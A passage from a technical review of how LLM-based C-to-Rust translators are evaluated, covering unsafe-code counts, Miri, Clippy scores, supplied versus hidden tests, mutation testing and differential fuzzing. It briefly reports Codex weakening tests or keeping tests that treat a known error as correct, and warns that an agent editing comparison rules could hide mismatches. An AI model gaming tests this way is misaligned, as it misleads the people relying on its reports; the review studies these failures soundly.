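In Schesch and Ernst's tests, ACTOR's output was about 50% unsafe on TRACTOR and 1% unsafe on CRUST-Bench, with the same agent framework and model. The main difference was that TRACTOR requires a C interface, so that C test programs can call the translated code, whereas CRUST-Bench provides Rust signatures to fill in and forbids calls to C.

Schesch and Ernst sorted the 14,791 unsafe constructs in ACTOR's TRACTOR output by cause:

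| Cause | Count |
|---|---|
| Raw-pointer types in signatures and casts | 5,957 |
| Pointer arithmetic | 3,931 |
| Conversions of C strings and pointers | 2,194 |
| Keeping the C interface | 1,648 |
| Reading, writing or copying raw memory | 527 |
| Calls to outside functions, such as the C library | 208 |
| Global variables that can change | 116 |
| Uninitialised or zero-filled structures | 70 |
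| Passing C pointers to safe libraries | 60 |
| Function pointers and callbacks | 36 |
| Other | 44 |

This is about 26 constructs per hundred lines of code, but the output is 50% unsafe by another measure in the same paper. The largest category also includes code that needs no `unsafe` keyword, because safe Rust code can name a raw-pointer type in a signature and create a raw pointer, but can't dereference one.

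Schesch and Ernst attribute nearly 2,000 constructs directly to the C interface and most of the others to it indirectly. A raw pointer that arrives from a C caller tends to spread, because each function that receives it can pass it on. The explanation is plausible, but the interface doesn't require half the code to be unsafe, since IDEAS converts the pointers in its wrappers and keeps the core safe. On 85 small synthetic programs, a single query to GPT-5.4 got 71 right with 2% unsafe code, while ACTOR in the Kiro framework got all 85 right with 15%. Some of ACTOR's unsafe code was probably avoidable.

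Reducing unsafe code can also introduce errors. On SPHINCS+, ACTOR's output in Kiro was 64% unsafe and passed all 128 variants, while its output in Claude Code was 25% unsafe and passed 116. The other 12 failed because of the truncations described earlier. The Kiro version passed a raw pointer, so all the bytes were available. Safe Rust needs a length, and if the translator chooses the wrong one, the program can produce the wrong output even though it is memory-safe.

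SmartC2Rust, whose output was only 2% unsafe, passed just 40 of the 338 TRACTOR cases. It produced about 7,000 lines of Rust, compared with ACTOR's 47,000. The unsafe percentage covers only the code a translator produced, so a system that handles only the easy programs will look safer than one that attempts them all.

An owner can also eliminate unsafe blocks by changing what the program is required to do. When Reboot had nearly finished translating picoc, a C interpreter, its reviewer found 83 unsafe blocks. The translator agent argued that calls to the operating system made them unavoidable. Wang and colleagues told it to use established libraries with safe interfaces for most of the calls. The agent removed all but four blocks, which it kept inside safe wrappers, but Wang and colleagues rejected those too. They had the interpreter stop with an error message instead of making two system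 calls, `fork` and `ftruncate`. The final count was zero, but the translation lacked two of picoc's features, and the libraries may contain unsafe code of their own.

### Sound unsafe code and Miri

Unsafe code is sound if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behaviour. Neither version of `transfer` above meets this standard. Both are ordinary functions that safe code can call, and nothing stops a caller from passing a null pointer. The version below also contains unsafe code, but it is sound:

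```rust
fn transfer(balances: &mut [i32], from: usize, to: usize, amount: i32) {
    if amount <= 0 { return; }
    assert!(from < balances.len() && to < balances.len());
    // SAFETY: the line above checks both positions.
    unsafe {
        *balances.get_unchecked_mut(from) -= amount;
        *balances.get_unchecked_mut(to) += amount;
    }
}
```

`get_unchecked_mut` skips Rust's check on array positions. That is harmless here because the `assert!` line panics first if either position is out of range. A count of unsafe operations gives the calling function a score of 2, the same as the unsound functions. The comment explains why the code is sound, but the compiler doesn't check that explanation. Arvinte and Cornelius note that the Linux kernel's Rust code includes such comments for developers to read and obey.

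Miri, an official Rust tool, can test some of these claims. *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust* (2023) describes it as an interpreter for MIR, a simplified form of the program that the Rust compiler produces. As Miri runs the program, it reports undefined behaviour, such as an access outside an array or to freed memory, and checks Rust's aliasing rules. Suppose a version of `transfer` turned its two raw pointers into mutable references before using them. If someone transferred money from an account to itself, an ordinary run might still leave the right balance, but Miri would report an error because two mutable references pointed to the same number.

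Miri checks only the code and inputs that a run exercises, so it would report nothing if every test used two different accounts. *Yuga* (2023) measured this with 27 planted memory bugs. Miri detected all 27 when the test included code that triggered the bug, and none without that code.

Translated programs often mix Rust with C. Miri executes the Rust but generally can't check what happens inside the C functions that the Rust calls. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) combined Miri with an interpreter for compiled C and found 46 instances of undefined or undesirable behaviour in 37 Rust libraries. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) used a different checker on library tests that Miri couldn't run and found eight previously unknown violations.

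Miri has experimental support for calling C libraries, but *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) reports that Miri is still several orders of magnitude slower than normal execution, which rules it out for large programs that mix C and Rust. Someone judging a drop-in library can still check the Rust side by running Miri on Rust tests that call the exported functions, but the C programs that use the library need other checks.

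### Scoring idiomatic quality

DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* aims for code that is safe and also matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. The usual automatic measure of quality and style is Clippy, a Rust tool with about 800 rules for spotting likely mistakes and unidiomatic code. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025) scores idiomatic quality by counting Clippy warnings and uses of unsafe code. A low unsafe count can therefore improve a translator's scores for both safety and style.

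Warning counts need to be adjusted for program size, and the result depends on which size is used. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) compared four Rust versions of seven coreutils programs and reported warnings per thousand lines of Rust. The human-written version of `pwd` has 163 lines, while C2Rust's has 5,859. If each had ten warnings, the human version would have 61 per thousand lines and C2Rust's only 1.7, so bloated code can look better on this measure.

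Dehghan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rate by the growth in code size:

(Rust lines ÷ C lines) × (warnings ÷ thousand Rust lines) = warnings per thousand lines of C

Two translations of the same C program then have the same denominator, and extra lines no longer improve the score.

A more serious problem is that Clippy looks for imperfect versions of normal Rust, and code that resembles C may not match its patterns. For example, Tadesse and colleagues point out that a rule about uninitialised vectors, Rust's growable arrays, can't apply to code that does the same thing with a raw pointer. In one comparison by Dehghan and colleagues, Clippy suggested a faster way to write a safe copying loop in Rustine's output, but didn't give that warning for C2Rust's version, which copied the data through raw pointers with a C function. C2Rust also turns Clippy's warnings off by default,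 so an evaluator has to turn them back on.

Tadesse and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for problems in the same code, and its results differed noticeably from Clippy's. Newer translators' output had fewer unsafe patterns than C2Rust's but often added new risks, including possible panics and slower code. The human-written programs did better on the safety-related categories but had many readability problems and unidiomatic passages, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard for a translator.

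People can judge style more directly. Schesch and Ernst report that when the TRACTOR evaluators tried six translators on libgit2, they rated ACTOR's output 4.2 out of 5 for idiomatic quality and the next best 3.6. How much that 0.6 difference means depends on how closely graders agree when they score the same code.

The closest available evidence comes from a different task, rating written summaries of Java and Python code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people's agreement on whether a summary covered the content had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was lower, 0.56 to 0.62, for conciseness and for how fluent and understandable the text was. Rust style is probably at least as much a matter of taste, so small differences between scores deserve little weight.

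### Restoring old vulnerabilities in mujs

Wang and colleagues tested security instead of inferring it from counts of unsafe code. They took 20 of the 30 publicly documented vulnerabilities in the JavaScript interpreter mujs, put them back into its latest C version, and used Reboot to translate the result into Rust without unsafe code. They then ran the original attack input for each vulnerability on both programs and compared the relevant C and Rust code by hand.

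They called a vulnerability mitigated if the memory corruption was gone but the program could still fail in another way.

| Type of fault in the C | Total | Eliminated | Mitigated | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Use-after-free | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exhausted stack | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integer overflow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong bytecode | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid read or null pointer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
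| All | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

No memory corruption remained, as expected from the compiler's guarantee. The two remaining faults both let a deeply nested input exhaust the stack, which safe Rust doesn't prevent. Some of the mitigated faults still let an attacker crash the program. In one, a multiplication in the C code overflowed, so the program allocated too small a buffer. The Rust version computes the correct size, tries to allocate that much memory, and aborts. In the release build, four of the 20 attack inputs still stop the interpreter.

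Testing with the attack inputs alone would have given too favourable a result, because one of the two remaining faults caused no crash in the normal builds. Wang and colleagues found it because the Rust code, like the C, had no limit on nesting depth and overflowed the stack in a build with less stack space.

Not every improvement came from Rust's rules. One stack fault disappeared because the translation stopped after 1,024 levels of recursion, a limit the C code lacked. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the public fixes during training and applied them instead of translating the faulty code. This matters most for the logic and stack faults, which safe Rust would allow, and less for memory corruption from buffer overflows and use-after-free, which the compiler rules out whether or not the model knew the fix. The study also covers only one translation of one program.

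*SafeTrans* covers many more programs but examines them less closely. A tool that searches for inputs leading to errors found 10,375 potential flaws in the 2,653 C programs, including 3,258 buffer overflows. Miri and two other Rust checkers reported no vulnerabilities in any of the translations. A manual analysis that covered only arithmetic overflows and null pointers found the surviving overflows mentioned earlier and a null-pointer error.

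The null-pointer error was in GPT-4o's translation of a B+ tree, a structure that keeps keys in order. To insert a new key, the C counts down from the last position and moves each existing key up by one. The Rust loop had the ends of its range the wrong way round:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys .. insertion_point).rev() { ... }
```

If the node holds one key and the new key belongs at position 0, the range runs from 1 to 0. Rust treats that range as empty, so the loop moves nothing and leaves a null pointer in the next slot. A later search follows the pointer and crashes. The reversed range would also compile in safe Rust, but there it would cause a wrong search result or a panic. The logic error became a memory error here because the translation used raw pointers.

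## Supplied tests and hidden tests

A test that inserts a key, then a smaller one, and then searches for both would expose a fault like the reversed loop range in that B+ tree. A translator that has this test can run it, find the fault and repair it, so a pass shows only that this one case works. If the translator never saw the test, a pass is also evidence that similar, untested cases work.

### Running C tests against Rust

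The simplest tests run both programs from the command line and compare the results. For TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues store each test as a file containing the arguments, standard input, environment variables and expected results. A script can set up files beforehand, and a monitoring tool records which files the program changes. These tests don't refer to the program's functions, so they still work after a complete redesign.

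Tests miss anything that the harness, the software that runs them, doesn't compare. Hassnain found that C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file in its own test. The test sent the output to `/dev/full`, which acts like a full disk, and checked only the error. In a poker program that SACTOR translated, one function returned true for every card. SACTOR's test printed the failure but ended with exit code 0, and the harness checked only the exit code.

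Tests for libraries usually call functions through the C interface. For each TRACTOR library, a small harness loads the C or the Rust version, passes in a stored state, calls a function and compares the returned state. This tests functions individually, but it puts wrapper code between the test and the translation. A faulty wrapper can make a correct Rust function fail, and a wrapper that does the function's work itself can hide an incorrect one.

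Some libraries also return results by calling a function that the caller supplies, so the harness has to record those calls. The library libcsv, which reads comma-separated files, has an option to report an empty unquoted field as a null pointer. In a translation by the system RustAssure, the caller can no longer tell the missing field in `a,,b` from the empty text in `a,"",b`. RustAssure's check of individual functions replaces such calls with stubs, so it can't detect this error.

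An idiomatic redesign changes the function signatures, so someone has to rewrite the C tests in Rust. In RustPrint, Le-Anh and colleagues have an agent do this after the translation is done, converting values to fit the new interface. The rewritten tests may check less than the originals. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues had three coding agents translate the tests of 50 C++ projects into Rust. The C++ tests ran 75% of the code's lines on average, and the Rust tests ran 61% to 65%. When the researchers planted small bugs in the code, the C++ tests caught 56% of them and the Rust tests caught 49% to 51%. The Rust tests did worse in 55% of projects, and in the worst case they lost nearly 70% of the original score.

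A translator can also leave out a test that would expose a bug. The system His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own on a text-buffer library instead of the project's tests. None of the 14 called `buffer_append_n`, which should append only the first *n* bytes of a text. The Rust version ignores *n*, so a request to append one byte of "hello" appends all five. When Hassnain ran the project's own test for this function, the Rust version failed.

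### Reboot's results on hidden tests

Wang and colleagues measured how much supplied tests can miss. Their system, Reboot, translates a program feature by feature. It had supplied tests for each of six interpreters and kept working until the Rust translation passed them all. The researchers then ran separate hidden tests.

| Interpreter | Supplied tests, all passed | Supplied tests per 1,000 lines of C | Line coverage of supplied tests | Hidden tests passed | Share |
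|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 | 102 | 88% | 134 of 146 | 92% |
| awk | 279 | 44 | 74% | 160 of 203 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 134 | 18 | 85% | 99 of 126 | 79% |
| mujs | 187 | 11 | 88% | 163 of 218 | 75% |
| picoc | 154 | 18 | 81% | 139 of 200 | 70% |
| pocketpy | 83 | 4 | 81% | 125 of 203 | 62% |
| All six | 1,688 | 24 | | 820 of 1,096 | 75% |

One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing the hidden tests, before looking at any translation. The researcher studied each program's features and wrote about ten small scripts for the interpreter to run. A coding agent then helped write more, and the researcher ran them all on the C program to confirm the expected outputs. The finished tests covered an average of 79% of lines.

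Programs with more supplied tests per thousand lines, a ratio calculated here from the paper's figures, generally did better on the hidden tests. The results did not closely follow line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. The supplied tests for awk had the lowest coverage, yet awk came second on the hidden tests. Six programs are too few to establish a pattern, and the largest programs also had the fewest tests for their size, so program size may explain part of the relationship between supplied tests and results.

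The results have other limits. Wang and colleagues translated each program only once because of the cost, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model. They also wrote the hidden tests themselves. A 75% pass rate on those tests doesn't mean that a quarter of real scripts would fail, because the tests are not a random sample of what users do and one missing feature may account for many failed tests.

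The gap also appears on much smaller programs. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen tests for each of six command-line programs averaging 424 lines. Its translations passed 89% of the hidden tests on average, and those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 passed 95%.

In Hassnain's survey of 34 systems, 25 run the translated program on inputs while repairing it. Only six of those 25 have reported results on inputs that the repair process never used, and for two of the six, those results cover only part of the evaluation.

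### Two full passes on mujs

Wang and colleagues also had the same agents translate each program all at once, without removing and restoring features. For the JavaScript interpreter mujs, they compared the results on Test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite. Only the 9,853 tests that the C version passes, out of roughly 11,725, count here. The table includes the version of mujs with 20 old vulnerabilities put back, which the agents translated separately.

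| Translation | Supplied tests | Hidden tests | Conformance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| mujs, by feature | 187 of 187 | 75% | 84% |
| mujs, all at once | 187 of 187 | 66%* | 36%* |
| mujs with old vulnerabilities, by feature | 187 of 187 | 78% | 77%* |
| mujs with old vulnerabilities, all at once | 187 of 187 | 66% | 29% |

An asterisk marks results that needed small fixes to the test harness, without which no test would have passed.

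On the supplied tests, the two translations of mujs look equally good. On the conformance tests, the all-at-once translation has 6,315 failures and the other has 1,585. When the same method is used on the two versions of mujs, the conformance results differ by about seven percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The difference between the methods is far larger, at 48 points.

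Wang and colleagues' own hidden tests showed a gap of only nine points on mujs. The researchers suggest that these tests were easier because they had written them fairly quickly. That explains why the weaker translation did better on them than on the conformance tests, but not why the stronger one did worse. The suites probably also differ in which features they test most. Whatever the cause, a hidden test suite can rank two translations correctly and still greatly understate the difference between them.

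The other interpreters show the same pattern. Awk, gnu-bc, picoc and wren each passed at least 98% of their supplied tests when translated all at once. They passed 72%, 67%, 49% and 86% of their hidden tests, respectively, each lower than with the feature-by-feature method. The agents never finished translating pocketpy this way, and their better attempt passed 50 of 83 supplied tests.

A simple calculation shows why a full pass on supplied tests is such weak evidence. Suppose a translation fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a judge draws *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* pass is

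(1 − p)ⁿ.

For 187 tests, this probability falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1.6%. So if the judge had drawn the 187 tests at random and kept them hidden, a full pass would be good evidence that the translation fails on fewer than about 1.6% of such inputs. But Reboot had the tests and repaired the program until all 187 passed, so a finished translation was almost certain to pass them, whatever it did on other inputs.

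The supplied tests are still useful. A failed test shows a definite fault, and fixing it improves the translation. But once an agent uses a set of tests to decide when to stop, the final score on that set no longer shows whether the translation is good.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Hidden tests can be weak too, so a judge needs some way to measure them. Besides line coverage, testers use branch coverage, the share of possible outcomes of the program's decisions that occur in the tests. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false. This C function charges a higher fee for amounts above 100:

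```c
int fee(int amount) {
    int result = 1;
    if (amount > 100)
        result = 5;
    return result;
}
```

Suppose the Rust translation has `amount >= 100` instead.

| Amounts tested | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 50% | no |
| 50, 150 | 100% | 100% | no |
| 50, 100, 150 | 100% | 100% | yes |

Both programs charge 1 for 50 and 5 for 150. They differ only at 100, where the C version charges 1 and the Rust version charges 5. Full coverage shows that the tests ran every line and took every branch, but not that they used the values on which the programs differ.

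Mutation testing looks for this weakness directly. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the changed program, which testers call a mutant. The mutation score is

mutants killed ÷ mutants that compile.

If the tests use only 50 and 150, the `>=` mutant of `fee` survives, which shows the tester that a test at 100 is missing. The tester can run this check on the C program before any translation exists.

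Some mutants survive because they behave the same as the original program. In the version of `transfer` that takes references, replacing `amount <= 0` with `amount < 0` has no effect, because transferring zero leaves both balances unchanged. No test can kill that mutant, so the best possible score may be below 100%. Even a high score doesn't prove that the tests would catch a model's mistakes, because changing one operator is not much like leaving out a whole feature.

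Hassnain used mutation testing to check the harnesses in the re-test of eleven translators. The harnesses caught from 20% of the planted bugs in C2SaferRust's programs to 91% in the one project available from PtrTrans. A clean result for C2SaferRust therefore means much less than one for PtrTrans. Of the bugs missed in C2SaferRust's programs, 935 could not be shown to be harmless. Of these, 619 were in code that the test inputs never ran, so higher coverage might have caught them. The other 316 were in code that did run, but the compared outputs did not reveal them. Heimdall is the only one of the 34 systems in the survey with a reported test of this kind for its own checking method.

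Coverage is a poor target for an agent that writes tests. Li and colleagues compared two versions of a system in which one agent translates C to Rust and another adds tests. In the first version, the testing agent tried to raise line coverage of the C code. In the second, it looked for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behaved differently. The researchers used both versions on 57 command-line programs and ran each version's translations on the other's tests. The first version's translations passed 58% of the second's tests, while the second version's translations passed 95% of the first's.

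This comparison exaggerates the difference because the disagreement version keeps only tests that some translation has already failed, which makes its tests harder. But the coverage version did badly even though its tests reached most of the code, which fits the `fee` example.

### Tests from Claude Mythos Preview

Many old C libraries have few usable tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had an agent write tests for 68 libraries from the second set of TRACTOR programs, using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. The agent worked in an isolated container with one C project and tools to read, write and edit files and run commands. Arvinte and Cornelius asked for 100% branch coverage. The tests could call only the library's public functions and had to avoid undefined behaviour, which the researchers' tools would detect.

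The median branch coverage was 91% and the average was 88%. The median cost was $4.20 per library, although a few expensive ones raised the average to $13.20. The agent typically wrote only two batches of tests before stopping. Arvinte and Cornelius inspected two libraries with much lower coverage and found that public functions couldn't reach the remaining code. None of the projects had more than 3,500 lines, so the result may not hold for a library the size of libgit2.

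Arvinte and Cornelius then used these tests as feedback while IDEAS translated the same libraries. The translations were as good as those made with expert-written tests, but the expert tests had added only two to seven fully correct translations out of 80, so there was limited room for a difference. The experiment shows that generated tests can replace expert ones as feedback on small libraries. It provides less evidence about whether they are good enough to judge the finished work.

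Pasternak and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 projects in C++, Python and Rust and had three agents write new ones. The agents' tests killed 72% to 82% of mutants on average, compared with 63% for the human tests. The gap was smaller on larger projects, where Codex's tests did about as well as the human ones. Part of the gap came from the number of tests, since Claude Code wrote far more than people did on most projects.

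Some of the tests checked nothing. When the researchers replaced every function body in the Rust projects with a stub, 11% to 15% of the agents' tests and 13% of the human-written tests still passed.

### When one model writes the program and its tests

These mutation scores measure whether the tests would detect a change to a program that is presumed correct. If the program is already wrong, a model may take the wrong behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes the same problem when models test their own code. Tests the models wrote after writing faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than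 tests written independently.

Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests, and found that in 75 of them it kept tests with faulty criteria for correct behaviour. In some cases, Codex had identified an error in the program but wrote a test that treated the error as correct. In others, it weakened a test until the test no longer checked the intended property.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that even when models received descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, their tests caught at most about 30% of those faults.

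A test that records what the C code does can't copy a mistake from the Rust translation. Arvinte and Cornelius generated their tests this way, before and separately from any translation. Tests that the model writes from the Rust lack this protection. Pasternak and colleagues found that tests written from the Rust code alone nearly always killed at least as many mutants as tests translated from C++. Choosing tests by mutation score alone would therefore favor the ones most likely to confirm the translator's errors.

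Even when the C program is the oracle, the model chooses the test inputs. A model that misses the special case at exactly 100 when it translates `fee` may also miss it when it writes the tests. Using a different model for the tests should help, but two models may miss the same cases, as the students who translated the same C programs by hand often did. Tests that people wrote for the original project before anyone thought of translating it are more independent.

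### Dividing the tests between translator and judge

An owner who has a C program and some tests can divide them as follows.

1. **Collect tests from several sources.** These might include the project's own tests, a public conformance suite, and tests that a model writes from the C. Run each one on the C program and record the result. Leave out tests that trigger undefined behaviour or give different results from run to run.

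2. **Split them by feature.** A random split may put nearly identical tests on both sides, which makes the hidden ones too easy. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which concerns building agents from specifications, supplies the main test for each decision and hides variants and boundary cases. It hides 30% to 60% of all tests. For `fee`, the translator could have the tests for 50 and 150 and the judge the test for 100. If possible, keep one whole source for the judge, as Wang and colleagues did with the conformance suite for mujs.

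3. **Measure the hidden tests before the translation starts.** Check their branch coverage on the C program, plant bugs in a copy of it, and write new tests for the bugs that survive. Dehghan and colleagues added tests by hand to their projects because low coverage could have inflated their results.

4. **Keep the hidden tests away from the agent.** TRACTOR's translators receive the C source and the files needed to build it, but not the test inputs or expected outputs. When the agent has finished, copy its work and run the hidden tests only on the copy. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested coding agents on a series of requests, two models scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when tests from earlier requests stayed in the project. Those tests protected working features and also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

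5. **Record the first hidden score.** Do this before telling the agent about any failure, and report it beside the supplied-test score. By the formula above, a full pass on 300 hidden tests would suggest a failure rate below 1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

6. **Replace hidden tests once the agent has seen them.** The agent needs the failing tests to repair the program, but from then on they are supplied tests. Write new hidden tests for the same features and run those on the repaired version.

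## Comparing the two programs on generated and live inputs

Replacing hidden tests after every repair is slow if people have to write them. A computer can generate inputs much faster, and running the C program on each input gives the expected result. In differential testing, a harness gives the same input to the C and Rust programs and compares what they do. An agent can choose the inputs, as in ACTOR's validation step, but generated inputs don't depend on a model's choice of cases.

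### The procedure

The harness repeats a short loop:

```
until time runs out:
    choose an input x
    run a checked build of the C on x
    if it reports undefined behaviour, set x aside and start again
    run the normal C build on x and normalise the result
    run the Rust program on x and normalise the result
    if the results differ, shrink x and save it
```

Each run should start from the same state. If both programs write to the same file, the second one starts with the first one's output already there. Running each program in its own process, with a fresh copy of the working directory, prevents this and keeps a crash in one from stopping the other. Calling both versions from a single process is much faster, but global variables then keep their values from one input to the next.

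Some differences between the results are legitimate, so the harness removes them before comparing. This is called normalising, but each normalising rule can hide a real fault.

| Harmless difference | What the harness does | Fault it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Memory addresses in the output | Replaces each address with a label | A pointer to the wrong place |
| Times and durations | Fixes the clock or blanks out the value | A wrong time-zone conversion |
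| Order of items, where none is promised | Sorts both outputs | A sorting program that doesn't sort |
| Last digits of floating-point numbers | Accepts a small relative difference | A rounding error that grows over many steps |

The last row is necessary because computers round after every floating-point operation. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A translation that adds the same numbers in a different order may therefore print a different last digit. The owner should write the normalising rules, since an agent that can edit them could hide a mismatch by adding a rule that treats it as harmless.

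When the results differ, the harness shrinks the input by repeatedly deleting part of it, running both programs again, and keeping the shorter version if the results still differ. This may reduce a 10,000-byte file to a dozen bytes, which makes the cause much easier to find. The harness also has to check each shorter input for undefined behaviour, because deleting bytes can turn a valid file into one that makes the C program overrun an array.

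Someone then has to work out which program is at fault, and sometimes neither is. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes a project to rewrite the part of the Linux kernel that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. The team copied the C parser out of the kernel, wrote a version in safe Rust with the same C interface, and compared the two field by field. One mismatch came from a calculation like this:

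```c
size = bits_per_pixel * width * height / 8;
```

C computes the product of width, height and bits per pixel as a signed 32-bit number. For a picture of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, the product is 2³², which doesn't fit.

| Version | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 536,870,912 |
| C, compiled with the kernel's options | 0 |
| C, compiled without them | undefined |
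| Rust with `wrapping_mul` | 0 |
| Rust with plain `*`, debug build | panic |

The kernel's developers compile it with an option that makes products that overflow wrap round to a smaller number. The harness had omitted that option, so the compiler optimised the C differently. Restoring the option removed the mismatch. So the inputs on which the C is defined can depend on the build command as well as the source code.

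The team then looked at the value on which the two programs now agreed and found that it was wrong. The driver was recording an image buffer size that was far too small. For some cameras the size was zero, which stops video from starting. The fault did not make memory unsafe, because the kernel limits its copies to the memory allocated. Another developer had reported it ten days earlier, and Klaus later submitted further patches. The comparison couldn't have revealed the fault by itself, since the Rust version reproduced it. The team noticed it only because a false alarm had drawn their attention to that line.

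### Setting undefined behaviour aside

C compilers can build a slower version of a program with added checks, called sanitizers, that detect errors as it runs. AddressSanitizer reports accesses outside an array or to freed memory, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports errors such as signed overflow, and MemorySanitizer reports decisions based on memory that the program never set. The harness runs each input on these builds first. If one of them reports an error, the C program has no defined result on that input, so a difference from the Rust program is not a translation error.

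Sanitizers miss some cases. AddressSanitizer puts a forbidden zone around each block of memory, so it doesn't detect a write that jumps over the zone and lands in another valid block. A tester can catch some of these missed cases by compiling the C with two different compilers, or at two optimisation levels, and examining any input on which the two builds behave differently.

A simpler filter checks only for crashes. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a C-to-Rust translation system that fuzzes each translation by running it on many automatically generated inputs. A generated C harness calls both versions of a function. When a runtime error stops the fuzzer, the system counts the error against the translation only if the Rust version fails and the C version does not.

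This rule discards many false alarms, but it can also create them. If the C program reads one element past the end of an array and continues with whatever value is there, while the Rust program panics, the system would count a translation error because only the Rust failed. Yet most owners would want the panic. With AddressSanitizer switched on, the C program would fail too, and the fuzzer would move on to the next input.

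The inputs that the harness sets aside are worth keeping because each one exposes a bug in the C, and running it on the Rust alone shows whether the translation handles it safely. Klaus tested this by putting an old vulnerability, which attackers had used to unlock phones, back into both versions of the camera parser. The vulnerability was a mismatch between the code that counts items to decide how much memory to allocate and the code that writes them. On the same input, the C wrote past the end of its memory and AddressSanitizer reported it, while the Rust panicked. The experiment also confirmed that the harness could detect this kind of fault, much as mutation testing does for a test suite.

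### Steering the inputs

Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. A GIF decoder rejects any file that doesn't begin with a marker such as `GIF89a`, and random bytes form those six characters about once in 280 trillion attempts. Both programs would reject nearly every file, so the harness would count millions of agreements without testing the decoder.

A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as libFuzzer, records which parts of the program each input reaches. It starts with a few inputs, changes them at random, keeps any result that reaches new code, and then changes those results further. If the decoder checks the marker one character at a time, a file that begins with `G` gets slightly further, so the fuzzer keeps it and tries changes to the next character. Each character has 256 possible values, so about 1,500 well-placed changes are enough to find all six. If the decoder compares the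 whole marker at once, a partly correct marker gets no further than a wrong one, so testers usually give the fuzzer some real GIFs to start from.

A fuzzer testing a translation should track coverage in both programs. The model may add a branch to the Rust that the C doesn't have, such as a special case for empty text, and a fuzzer that tracks coverage only in the C can't detect whether its inputs reach that branch.

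Fuzzing a single function is harder than fuzzing a whole program because a fuzzer produces bytes, but a C function may expect a linked list or depend on a global variable that another function has already set. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024) was an early study that used fuzzing to check models' translations of code from real projects. It criticises hand-made benchmarks for consisting mostly of single functions that use only simple types such as numbers. Whole projects were too large for the models, so the study used extracts that kept the original global variables and user-defined types.

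Testing an extracted function makes faults easier to locate, but the harness may build a list that no caller in the real program would create. A mismatch on that list is a false alarm unless the owner wants the function to handle any list.

Interpreters and compilers need inputs with even more structure. Almost any random text is a syntax error in JavaScript, so two versions of mujs would both reject it without running any code. A structure-aware fuzzer builds its inputs from a grammar. One rule might define an expression as either a number or two expressions joined by a plus sign. The fuzzer applies such rules repeatedly to produce valid programs. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes how a developer used this approach on Gleam, a language that compiles to both Erlang and JavaScript, where the two outputs should behave the same. But the fuzzer can produce only what its grammar describes.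 If the grammar leaves out regular expressions, the fuzzer will never test them, and malformed programs need a separate fuzzer.

Language models can also look for inputs that reveal bugs. The Gleam developer first asked a model to study past bug reports and find more edge cases. It tried a great many ideas that failed and found one bug, at a cost of about $20. Google has had far more success with BigSleep, a system that uses language models to find security bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared BigSleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. That method tends to underestimate the overlap, and the estimate from separate experiments was about 60%.

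By either figure, each tool found many bugs that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both. The numbers may not apply to translation, because both tools were searching for vulnerabilities in one program rather than differences between two. The recommendation probably still applies, because a model can read the two sources and identify a possible difference at exactly 100, while a fuzzer tries combinations that nobody would think of.

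### What a run of agreements shows

As with hidden tests, if the two programs disagree on a share *p* of the inputs drawn from some source, the chance that *n* independent inputs all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after *n* agreements, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

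p ≈ 3/n.

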